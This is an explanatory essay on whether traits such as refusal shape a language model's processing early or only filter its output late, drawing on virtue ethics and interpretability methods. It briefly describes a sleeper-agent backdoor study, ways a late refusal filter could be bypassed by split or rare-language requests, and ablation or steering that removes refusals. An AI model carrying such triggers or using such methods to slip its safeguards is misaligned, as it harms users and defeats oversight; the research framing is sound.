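# Whether a trait shapes a language model's processing from early on or only filters its final output

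## The question, and how a language model turns text into an answer

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. These assistants show fairly stable habits, such as declining some requests, admitting some mistakes, and giving way to users on some points but not others. Researchers can now look inside these networks to investigate where such a habit takes effect in the computation between a person's message and the assistant's reply.

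Suppose someone asks two assistants how to make a nerve agent, and both answer "I can't help with that." Nobody could tell from the replies that the two networks produced them differently. The first network represents the request as dangerous while still processing its text. It uses that representation in later steps to infer who might be asking and determine what reply would suit, and no recipe forms. The second network processes the request much as it would a question about making soap. It begins to form a recipe, but a step near the end replaces it with a refusal.

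A trait here means a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour, such as honesty, caution or deference. The first assistant is an example of upstream shaping, in which the trait changes what the model attends to, infers or represents before its response has settled. The second is an example of output filtering, in which the response, or the inclination towards it, forms as it would without the trait, and a later step blocks or replaces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a similar, long-standing distinction in ethics between people who do right without a struggle and people who must first master a contrary desire.

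Both definitions require comparing what the network computes with roughly what it would have computed without the trait. In a real model, a trait may also do some of both, influencing how the model interprets a request and then filtering the output late in processing. The question is therefore partly one of degree, and the answer may differ between traits such as refusal and honesty.

Some filters sit outside the model. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) notes that ChatGPT is an application built around a model, and that it includes safety filters that block harmful replies. If a developer runs a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) on a model's output, that classifier is a filter because it acts on text the model has already written. The open question is what happens inside the model, and following it requires a rough understanding of how a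 model works.

### From text to the next token

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Models were bad at counting the r's in "strawberry" for a long time because they received the word as a few tokens, not as letters. For each token, the network looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Through training, tokens that appear in similar contexts come to have similar vectors.

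The vectors then go through a stack of layers, from 12 to more than 100 by Barolo's count. A forward pass is one run over the text so far, from the first layer to the scores for the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes during this pass. They are distinct from its parameters, or weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same from one text to the next.

At every token position the network keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but each layer reads from it and adds its result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line:

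$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream at some position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the two halves of that layer add to the stream.

The first half, attention, moves information from one position to another. For each token it computes a query (roughly, the kind of information relevant to this position), a key (the kind of information this position holds) and a value (the information itself). It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel and pick up different relations in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that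 in the models behind today's chat assistants, each head can read only from its own position and earlier ones.

That restriction matters when looking for the point where a network detects harm. The activations at the word "kill" are the same in "How do I kill a stalled process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour's dog?", because the text up to that point is the same. The network can distinguish the computing question from the cruel one only later in the text, where attention can combine "kill" with "process" or "dog".

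The feed-forward half of a layer works on each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a large set of pattern detectors. Each detector responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own vector to the stream, in proportion to how strongly it responds.

At the bottom of the stack the residual stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token. By the top, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it has become something from which one can read the next-token prediction directly. The network does so with a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

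$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)\right)$$

$h_L$ is the residual stream after the last layer, and LN is a rescaling step. Multiplying by $W_U$ gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network computes these probabilities at the last position, the only position with access to the whole text. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, a whole conversation can affect the next token only through the 4,096 numbers at that position, which are updated over 32 layers.

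Software then picks a token, usually with some randomness that favours likelier ones, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds, and the procedure itself doesn't require a complete draft of the answer at any point. When people say a model "forms the bad answer and then blocks it", they can only mean that the activations already favour such an answer or contain information that could be used to produce one.

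Because every component adds to the same stream, the final scores are, apart from the rescaling, a sum of separate contributions. In an invented example of a late filter, the running total three quarters of the way up the stack gives "Sure" a score of 6 and "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a score of 4. If these were the only candidates, softmax would give "Sure" a probability of about 88 per cent. The remaining layers add 5 to the score of "I", which then leads by 9 to 6 and has a probability of about 95 per cent. A network with upstream shaping could produce the same final scores without "Sure" ever having been ahead.

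In real networks, a vector from the middle layers may not be in a form that $W_U$ can decode, and a single refusal may draw on many heads and detectors at once. But Elhage and colleagues also point out that what one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. A late filter that outweighs the original answer without deleting it would therefore leave traces of that answer, which researchers can look for.

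### Two senses of "upstream"

We can picture the computation as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. "Upstream" may then mean lower down, in an earlier layer of the same forward pass, or further left, in an earlier part of the text.

The user's message comes first in the text, then any reasoning the model writes out, then the answer. The format OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models makes this order explicit. If a user asks what 2 + 2 is, the model might first note in an "analysis" channel that this is simple arithmetic and that it should give the answer. It then writes "2 + 2 = 4" in a "final" channel meant for the user. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer in the same way, as parts of one token sequence, and attention can carry information from the reasoning into the answer.

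OpenAI also warns developers that it did not train the written reasoning to the same safety standards as the final output, and tells them not to show it to users because it might contain harmful content. The reasoning could therefore include something harmful that the answer leaves out, which would be output filtering in the textual sense.

A trait can act early in the text but late in the network's layers. For example, a network might represent a request as harmful at the last word of the user's message, before it generates any of the answer, but only in its upper layers. A claim that a trait acts "early" therefore needs to specify both a position in the text and a layer.

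At any given layer, attention can read only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. So if the network reaches a conclusion near the top layer at one position, later positions can use it only near the top. But once the model has written a token, that token enters the next forward pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it. Suppose the last few layers change the first word of a reply from "Sure" to "I", which begins a refusal. The change acts as a filter on that word, but the word then becomes part of the input for the rest of the reply, and the network may well compute the remainder of the refusal from the first layer up. A study that examined only the middle of the refusal would then find no sign of the late change.

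### Base models and post-training

A network acquires its traits in training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, it predicts each next token in text totaling trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, training software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no consistent tendency to answer people.

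*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline for gambling rules and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

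That further training is called post-training, and a network that has been through it is a post-trained model. Developers first used it to make models follow instructions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, list later purposes, including making models truthful and having them refuse harmful requests. During post-training, developers deliberately train in most of the traits this report discusses.

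Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The network still predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but now trains only on questions paired with good answers. It learns to produce similar replies, token by token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model using judgements of whole responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements by giving each response a single score. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method also trains the language model on what to avoid.

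Direct preference optimisation has the same goal, but it adjusts the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, takes its reward from tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result.

None of these methods adds a new component to the network. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper whose three-step procedure became standard, reports that its tuned models have the same architecture as the GPT-3 models they were trained from. So if a post-trained model contains a filter, the filter consists of ordinary attention heads and feed-forward blocks with altered weights.

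The training signal does not determine which of the two designs will emerge either, because it depends on the text that the model produces or assigns a probability to. A network that never moves towards the harmful answer can get the same score as one that moves towards it and turns away in the last few layers. Training might settle on whichever design requires the smaller change to the network, but it is far from obvious which one that is.

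The base model is also the closest available approximation to the same network without the trait, so we can use it for the comparison that the definitions of shaping and filtering require. The comparison is imperfect because post-training changes tone, format and much else along with the trait.

### Why the difference matters

A developer who tests an assistant on ten thousand harmful requests may see it refuse them all, whether the trait behind the refusals shapes processing from early on or only filters the output. The two designs are more likely to behave differently on requests unlike any in training. A filter that responds to the usual wording of dangerous requests could miss one in a rare language, or one that a user has split into harmless-looking steps, and let through an answer the model had already largely formed. With early shaping, if the network misreads the situation at the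 start, all later processing builds on that mistake, and there may be no second check to catch it. Both designs can fail, so a developer who does not know which one an assistant has cannot tell which unfamiliar cases to worry about. A long record of refusals is a series of similar actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to credit a person with a virtue on the basis of one action or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing the person's reasons.

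## Virtue and self-control: does good character change what a person sees?

Two dinner guests both leave the last slice of cake for someone else. One badly wanted it and held back, while the other was not tempted. On Aristotle's account in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, only the guest who was not tempted has the virtue of temperance. The guest who held back has *enkrateia* (continence or self-control), which means acting well despite an inclination to do otherwise. Aristotle also describes the incontinent person, who knows what she ought to do and gives in anyway.

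Continence is still respectable. *Virtue and Continence* (Liberti, 2022) points out that Aristotle separates it from stubbornness, because the continent person holds out for good reasons, whereas the stubborn person clings to a position. But he ranks continence below virtue, because the continent person's reason and appetite conflict. Aristotle had bodily pleasures in mind, such as food, drink and sex. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug, 2022) notes that modern writers tend to apply the distinction between virtue and continence more widely, to courage and other virtues.

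So far the two guests differ in what they want. Some twentieth-century philosophers considered an earlier difference, in what a person sees. Iris Murdoch's *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) gives a well-known example. A mother feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, pert and juvenile, yet she treats her impeccably and hides her opinion. In time she begins to suspect that she herself is snobbish and jealous, and she makes an effort to look again. She comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. Murdoch stipulates that the mother's conduct stays the same throughout, and to ensure this she suggests imagining that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died.

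No one could tell from a record of every visit when the mother changed. At first her politeness hides contempt, much as a continent person's good conduct hides a contrary desire, and by the end it expresses what she sees. The example makes it plausible that a moral change can happen entirely in perception, but it does not establish the much stronger claim that perception explains why good people act well.

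### McDowell's argument for silencing

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes the stronger claim, using kindness as his example. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation calls for it. She acts because the situation calls for kindness, rather than from blind instinct like a lioness defending her cubs, so she must be aware that it does. The kind person therefore has a reliable sensitivity to a certain kind of requirement, and McDowell counts what she learns through it as knowledge.

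McDowell argues that this sensitivity is the whole of kindness, not just one ingredient. If a person needed some further incentive to act, such as a good reputation, her act would not count as kind, so her awareness of what the situation requires must be her complete reason for acting. A virtue is whatever accounts for the actions that display it, and because the sensitivity accounts for kind actions, he concludes that it is the virtue.

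One objection is that another person could see exactly what the kind person sees and still not help. Kindness would then require something besides perception, perhaps a stronger will or more compassion. McDowell, following Aristotle, replies that the person who doesn't help does not see quite the same thing. He may know that his friend needs help, but his desire to do something else clouds his appreciation of that fact.

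This claim rests mainly on an argument about continence, without which it looks like special pleading. Suppose a courageous soldier decides to stay at his post by weighing the danger, as a reason to run, against the importance of holding the line. McDowell asks why we should not picture this weighing as feeling an inclination to run that is as strong as the weight the soldier gives the danger. A continent soldier feels that inclination and overcomes it. If the courageous soldier weighs the danger too, both are doing the same thing, and Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence becomes unintelligible. McDowell concludes that the courageous soldier does not weigh the danger at all. His view of the situation silences it, meaning that he knows he may die but does not, here and now, see this as any reason to leave.

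McDowell had set out the idea a year earlier in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). According to *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022), he argued there, against the philosopher Philippa Foot, that moral reasons do not depend on what a person happens to desire. In the passage that Haug quotes as the core of the view, McDowell says that a requirement of virtue, properly appreciated, is never weighed against other considerations, even on a scale that always tips towards virtue. He limits this claim to situations where virtue clearly requires something, and he concedes that the virtue we usually meet is tainted with continence.

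McDowell's virtuous person still notices facts such as danger. He explains a virtuous act in two stages. First, the person brings her whole conception of how to live to all the facts that could give her a reason to act, and one of them stands out. That fact then engages a particular concern, and she acts. The gravity of a danger can matter while she is working out whether courage requires her to face it, but once she sees that it does, the danger gives her no reason to run. McDowell denies that anyone could write her conception of how to live down as a code, because however carefully they drafted the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong.

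Critics may still doubt that perception alone could move anyone to act. They would split the kind person's state into a neutral awareness that a friend is in trouble and a separate desire to help. McDowell answers that the relevant desire is her conception of how to live, which we can specify only by pointing to how she sees particular situations. His argument concerns how we understand people, and it doesn't settle whether recognising and responding are separate steps in the process that produces behaviour. Researchers can investigate that question directly in a neural network.

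### An evening worked through both accounts

McDowell's own everyday example is a person, here called Anna, who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. On the outweighing account, she has a reason to go to the party and a stronger reason to stay with her friend, and a virtuous Anna differs from a continent Anna only in how strong these reasons are. With invented strengths of 3 for going and 8 for staying, she stays but presumably still feels some wish to be at the party. If the party were better and the reason to go rose to 7, she would stay with more difficulty, and at 9 she would go.

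On the silencing account, Anna takes in both facts, and her friend's trouble becomes the salient one. The party then no longer counts as a reason to leave, however good it is, although she still knows she would enjoy it. A fact that bears on whether her friend needs her could change her mind, for instance that his sister is already with him. A continent Anna would also judge that she should stay, but the party would still appeal to her as a reason to leave, and she would have to resist it.

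One evening's choice cannot settle which account is right, and even a long series of choices may not, because both accounts could fit everything Anna does while differing on how she comes to do it. The outweighing account doesn't have to imply that a good enough party would eventually win, since its defender can give the friend's need a weight that no party could match. McDowell's account could also fit Anna choosing the party, since he allows the size of a sacrifice to affect whether virtue demands it at all.

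*Virtuous Construal* (Vigani 2019) reconstructs a further argument of McDowell's against outweighing. If Anna has already taken the party's appeal into account in reaching her judgement, it is puzzling that a continent person still feels that appeal afterwards. This argument is less convincing, because a desire could persist after the judgement has gone against it, just as the losing side in a tug of war goes on pulling.

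### Whether virtue can cost anything

Vigani defends silencing but concedes that the outweighing account, which Anne Margaret Baxley named the overriding view, appears dominant among philosophers. Its defenders can say that a virtuous host counts the cake's deliciousness as a reason to take another piece, but that fairness to her guests easily overrides it. In *The Price of Virtue* (2007), Baxley objects to silencing because being virtuous can involve loss, and a wise person recognises this. Haug reports her example of a loyal son who turns down an attractive job to look after an ailing parent. The son does the right thing but still has reason to feel pained about his career.

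McDowell invites this objection by writing that no sacrifice that virtue demands can count as a genuine loss. Jeffrey Seidman, another critic, imagines a shopkeeper who can save the business that supports his family only by acting dishonestly. Seidman argues that if losing the shop would not matter to him, we cannot understand why he struggled so hard to keep it open.

Vigani replies that silencing happens only in practical reasoning, when a person works out what to do. For a virtuous shopkeeper, the threat of closure does not count as a reason to be dishonest. He can still mourn the shop afterwards and be angry at the recession or the corrupt developer that put him in this position.

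She also uses the idea of construal, a person's interpretation of a situation, to explain how silencing might work psychologically. People attend to some features more than others, then interpret and categorise them with mental frameworks built up over time. In her example, a man drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. A virtuous passer-by construes this as an occasion to help. Her ideas about how one acquires things don't include taking other people's property, so the thought of enriching herself does not fit what she sees. A vicious passer-by sees only a chance to enrich herself. A continent passer-by is drawn to both construals and has to resist one.

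Vigani accepts that the vicious passer-by is therefore as free of inner struggle as the virtuous one, so a lack of conflict alone is no evidence of good character. In her view, virtuous people stand out because they understand the situation correctly and because silencing happens to them reliably when virtue makes a clear demand.

Vigani argues that construal drives action, citing research on people with a deep fear of rejection, who tend to see rejection in ambiguous situations and then become hostile. This research supports the claim that an early interpretation can determine what people think they have reason to do. It does not show that one construal can exclude all competing construals, which silencing requires.

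Liberti takes Vigani's side with a harder case. The Italian lawyer Ambrosoli uncovered the fraudulent financial empire of the banker Sindona and was killed for it in 1979. He knew the danger and had several chances to drop the case. Liberti thinks a virtuous Ambrosoli would still have valued his family's safety. She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who argues that what a consideration contributes depends on the rest of the situation. A promise, for example, normally gives someone a reason to act, but not if he made it under duress. Similarly, the safety of Ambrosoli's family still matters to him, but it gives him no motive to drop the case when the only way to protect them is to give in to the mafia. He regrets the circumstances but not his choice. On Liberti's account, he deliberates about how to avoid corruption, whereas a continent lawyer also has to deliberate about why he should.

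Haug argues that middle positions of this kind are unstable. Against Vigani, he argues that the shop must have real value if the shopkeeper's grief is to make sense, but no value if the shopkeeper is to see nothing in favour of saving it. Against Baxley and Susan Stark, who allow a virtuous person to feel regret but deny that she has any desire to act on it, he uses a case from Marcia Baron. At the scene of an accident, a man has to help a dying stranger before his wife, who is in pain but not in danger. Haug argues that if the man may feel anguish about this, he will very likely also want to go to her first, since decades of research link negative emotions to an urge to remove their causes. Even a better man would have that urge, because on ordinary days it is part of being a loving husband, and he cannot simply stop feeling it in a rare emergency. The virtuous husband then has a contrary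 inclination too, and he differs from a continent one only in how strong it is or how often he has it.

Haug thinks silencing is the wrong ideal for human beings, but he argues that if virtue doesn't involve silencing, it differs from self-control at most in degree. He allows that people who often face the same costly choice could train themselves to feel the loss without being tempted.

The conditional seems right about people, but it depends on how human emotions happen to work. Haug calls the link between feeling and wanting contingent, and we cannot assume that it holds in a language model. A network might represent every reason for giving a harmful answer without having any tendency to give it, and only experiments on the network could show whether this happens.

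### Character in language models

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies Aristotle's distinction to language models. An assistant's acceptable answer could come from a stable representation of the relevant value, from a reaction to signs that someone is testing it, or from a mechanism that produces refusals. Tests of output alone cannot tell these apart. Zare sketches the possible difference with two equations, which in simplified notation are:

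$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, c_t)$$

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, \hat{c}_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the system's internal state at step $t$, $c_t$ is its actual context, $\hat{c}_t$ is its estimate of that context, and $a_t$ is its action. $F$ updates the state and $\pi$ selects the action, and both depend on what the system has learned and remembers. Zare treats the quality of the estimate $\hat{c}_t$ as an important part of practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for good judgement about particular cases. Two systems with the same $\pi$ can act differently because one has misjudged its context.

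The estimate plays roughly the same role as sensitivity in McDowell's account. But Zare's steps are successive turns or actions, in which the system's earlier output comes back as input, not layers within a forward pass. The distinction between reading a situation and acting on that reading is also useful for thinking about early and late layers, but applying it there extends Zare's account.

Zare accepts that current models contain representations of emotion concepts that affect their behaviour, but argues that character requires three more things. The first is regulatory embodiment, meaning that the system has internal variables that matter to its continued operation and that it cannot ignore. For example, a drained battery limits a robot even if later text contradicts a statement that the battery is drained. The second is temporal continuity, meaning that past events change how the system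 evaluates things and do not only add retrieved text to its input. The third is an integrated self-model, which ties this history to lasting values that a new prompt cannot simply replace. Zare admits having argued, but not demonstrated, that these conditions are necessary.

In Zare's summary, Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) argue that robotic AI systems cannot literally be virtuous because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. Zare asks instead what kind of system could have a character in principle. Neither position settles where in a model's processing a trait takes effect, since a model with no stakes, history or self could still read requests differently because of its training.

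Zare also proposes three kinds of test but reports no results. In a grounding test, researchers would give an agent an enforced limit, such as a fixed number of tool calls, and compare its planning with that of an agent that has only read about such a limit. In a perturbation-and-release test, they would push a model's internal state off course for a sustained period, stop, and see whether appropriate responses return in contexts that do not repeat the original prompt. They would compare the model with a system that behaves identically in ordinary evaluations but acquired that behaviour differently, such as through prompting instead of training. In a longitudinal test, they would follow an agent with a body and a memory and check whether experience changes its judgement even when nobody inserts the relevant memory into its input.

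The perturbation test comes closest to addressing whether a trait shapes a model's processing or only filters its output, but it measures how durable the trait is. A model with a reliable late filter might recover as well as one that interprets situations differently, just as a person with strong self-control may behave well for a lifetime. Zare notes that a bad disposition can also be stable, so recovery does not show that a trait is good.

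### What each picture predicts

A trait that shapes a model's processing from early on resembles virtue as McDowell describes it. The match between output filtering and continence is looser, because McDowell's continent person shares much of the virtuous person's outlook and recognises what she ought to do. A filter inside a network might respond only to certain words, which would make it more like Aristotle's stubborn person. Even so, early shaping and output filtering lead to different expectations about what a model notices, whether a contrary inclination remains, and how broadly the trait applies.

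In *Virtue and Salience* (2016), Chappell and Yetter-Chappell argue that what grabs a person's attention reveals what she cares about. In an example they borrow, a white man named Tim takes a taxi that has driven past a black woman and her daughter to reach him. They think Tim shows a lack of concern if the discrimination does not strike him at all, and they think worse of him if he notices it and does not care. They also point to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people were less willing to obey orders to give electric shocks when the victim was closer.

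If a model's trait works in a similar way, it should change which features of a request the model represents and uses before it starts forming a reply. If the trait is only a filter, the model should process the request much as it would without the trait until a late step, where the filter acts. A trait could shape processing even if the model still represents the harmful option, because McDowell's soldier also knows about the danger. The relevant test is whether later steps treat that option as something to pursue.

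A continent person still feels the pull of what she turns down. Likewise, if a model only filters its output, the inclination towards the harmful or flattering answer should remain somewhere in its activations and drive the reply when researchers disable the filter. If the trait silences that inclination, disabling a late step should not release an answer that was already forming. Haug's argument gives a reason to expect cases in which the pull is weak but present, so researchers need to measure its strength. They also need to distinguish a pull from a representation of what is lost by refusing. A model might represent that a toxicology student will go without a useful answer and still have no tendency to provide it, much as Liberti's Ambrosoli values his family's safety without being tempted to drop the case.

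McDowell thinks nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. A kind person has to recognise when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, so her kindness involves a sense of fairness. A model's traits need not be so unified, but a trait that changes how a model reads situations should also affect other tasks that depend on the same reading, even if they call for a quite different reply. An assistant whose honesty works this way should avoid making false statements and also notice a misleading chart in a report it is summarising. If its honesty only filtered out its own false statements, it might summarise the report without mentioning the problem with the chart.

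Reach is the weakest evidence of the three. A developer could train a filter on so many kinds of task that it seems to work everywhere, and shaping could occur on only a few. According to Haug, people can train away a contrary inclination in situations they meet regularly and still feel torn in a rare one. Likewise, a trait might shape how a model processes familiar requests from early on, but only correct the output late, or have no effect, when a request is unlike anything in the model's training.

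## Tests that tell upstream shaping from output filtering

Two toy models show which experiments can distinguish early shaping from a late filter. In both, a harm signal $H$ equals 1 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. Partway through the network, the model computes a number, called the plan, that measures how far it leans towards complying. The last layer turns the plan into a final score, and the model complies if the score is above zero and refuses if it is below.

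$$\text{Model A:}\quad \text{plan} = 2, \qquad \text{score} = \text{plan} - 5H$$

$$\text{Model B:}\quad \text{plan} = 2(1-H) - 3H, \qquad \text{score} = \text{plan}$$

Models A and B both score 2 on a harmless request and comply, and both score −3 on a harmful one and refuse. Model A filters only its output, because it forms the same plan for every request and its last layer subtracts 5 when the harm signal is on. In Model B, the harm signal changes the plan, and the last layer only passes it on.

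A researcher who looked inside the models during a harmful request would find the following:

| Experiment on a harmful request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the harm signal | 1 | 1 |
| Read the plan | 2 | −3 |
| Remove the last layer | 2, complies | −3, refuses |
| Patch in only the plan from a harmless run | −3, refuses | 2, complies |
| Erase the harm signal from the start | 2, complies | 2, complies |
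| Erase the harm signal after the plan has formed | 2, complies | −3, refuses |

The researcher patches in the plan by running the model on a harmless request, saving the plan it forms (2 in both models) and inserting that number into the harmful run. Model A then computes 2 − 5 = −3 and still refuses. Model B has no step after the plan that would stop it, so it complies.

Two of these experiments cannot distinguish Model A from Model B. A test for the harm signal finds it in both, because it feeds A's filter and B's plan. Erasing the signal from the start makes both models comply. If someone did this to a real model and its refusals disappeared, they would know that refusing depends on the signal, but not whether the signal shapes the plan or only filters the output. They could find out by also measuring the plan, because erasing the signal leaves it at 2 in Model A but raises it from −3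 to 2 in Model B.

The residual stream of a real network holds thousands of unlabelled numbers at each position, and researchers have to work out which combinations of them serve as the harm signal or the plan.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for a harm signal, they could run the model on a thousand requests, record the residual stream at the last word of each, and label every request as harmful or harmless. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey called *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the usual linear form:

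$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

As before, $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a probability for each label. If the probe correctly sorts requests outside its training set, the information is present at that layer and position in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A flexible enough probe can also succeed by learning patterns unrelated to harm. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend keeping probes simple, training a second probe on random labels, and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's.

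Even a probe that passes this check may detect information that the model never uses, perhaps left over from earlier processing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, observes that early studies largely assumed that models use what probes find. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter.

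Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, factual statements to judge as true or false, and told it to answer incorrectly. They split the model's activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with an existing truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

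Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for the shared features against 8.5 for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to what the model used. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, regardless of whether the statements were true, so it did not make the model honest.

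The opposite mistake is to conclude that a layer doesn't matter because a probe recovers little information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how both mistakes could arise in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, changing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little information about the count.

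Researchers often want a direction in the space of activations as well as a classifier. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations over examples with the trait, average them over examples without it, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{no trait})$$

The difference-of-means direction, $v$, is the model's average activation when it refuses minus its average activation when it complies. For example, if activations had only two numbers and these averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), $v$ would be (3, 0). The dot product of $v$ with a new activation measures how far that activation points in the refusal direction. The two sets of examples should match in everything except the trait. If the refused requests mention chemicals more often, $v$ will partly be a direction for chemistry.

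A difference-of-means direction can detect a behaviour very well without representing what its builders intended. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024. The experimenters built their direction from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, yet the direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the large distance between the two groups of activations, which would make them separable along many directions. The direction is therefore useful for monitoring, but its accuracy does not establish that it is the model's representation of danger.

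### Changing the activations

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model is running:

$$h_\ell \rightarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. In the two-number example, steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves an average compliant activation from (1, 1) to (4, 1), the refusal average. If adding $v$ makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones, then $v$ influences refusal. Researchers also try random vectors of the same length to check whether any push that large would have the same effect.

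A direction that detects something perfectly may still be useless for steering. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked it about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and about real ones. A probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But steering with the difference-of-means direction made the model invent more answers, not fewer. Steering did work on the model's habit of wrapping data in code markers. A single direction both detected the habit and removed it on every query, and none of 100 random directions affected it.

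The difference-of-means direction for invented names may have been a bad one because, according to Galeone and colleagues, it captured differences in how the prompts were built. The experiment shows that good detection does not guarantee control, but the model may still have used its knowledge of which names were invented.

Successful steering does not show when a trait normally acts. Adding 5 to Model B's score at the end makes the model comply, even though its refusal was determined much earlier. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering may affect several features at once or produce the behaviour through a route the network does not normally use.

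Ablation removes something instead of adding it. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h_\ell \rightarrow h_\ell - \frac{h_\ell \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

With $v$ = (3, 0), this turns (4, 1) into (0, 1). Researchers can also ablate a whole attention head or layer by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on what they removed. That may only reflect general damage, since a model that can no longer write sentences can't write refusals either. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the model still answered every statement with "True" or "False".

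Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it using the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite some activations with the saved ones, and see whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts have the same language and sentence structure, so a patch has an effect only if it carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language. For a trait such as refusal, the best pair would be two requests with nearly the same wording, one harmful and one harmless.

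Researchers can patch activations in two directions, and neither result implies the other. If inserting activations from the harmless run into the harmful one removes the refusal, the original activations were necessary for it. If the model refuses when researchers insert activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, the inserted activations were sufficient to cause refusal.

### Late patches and backup parts

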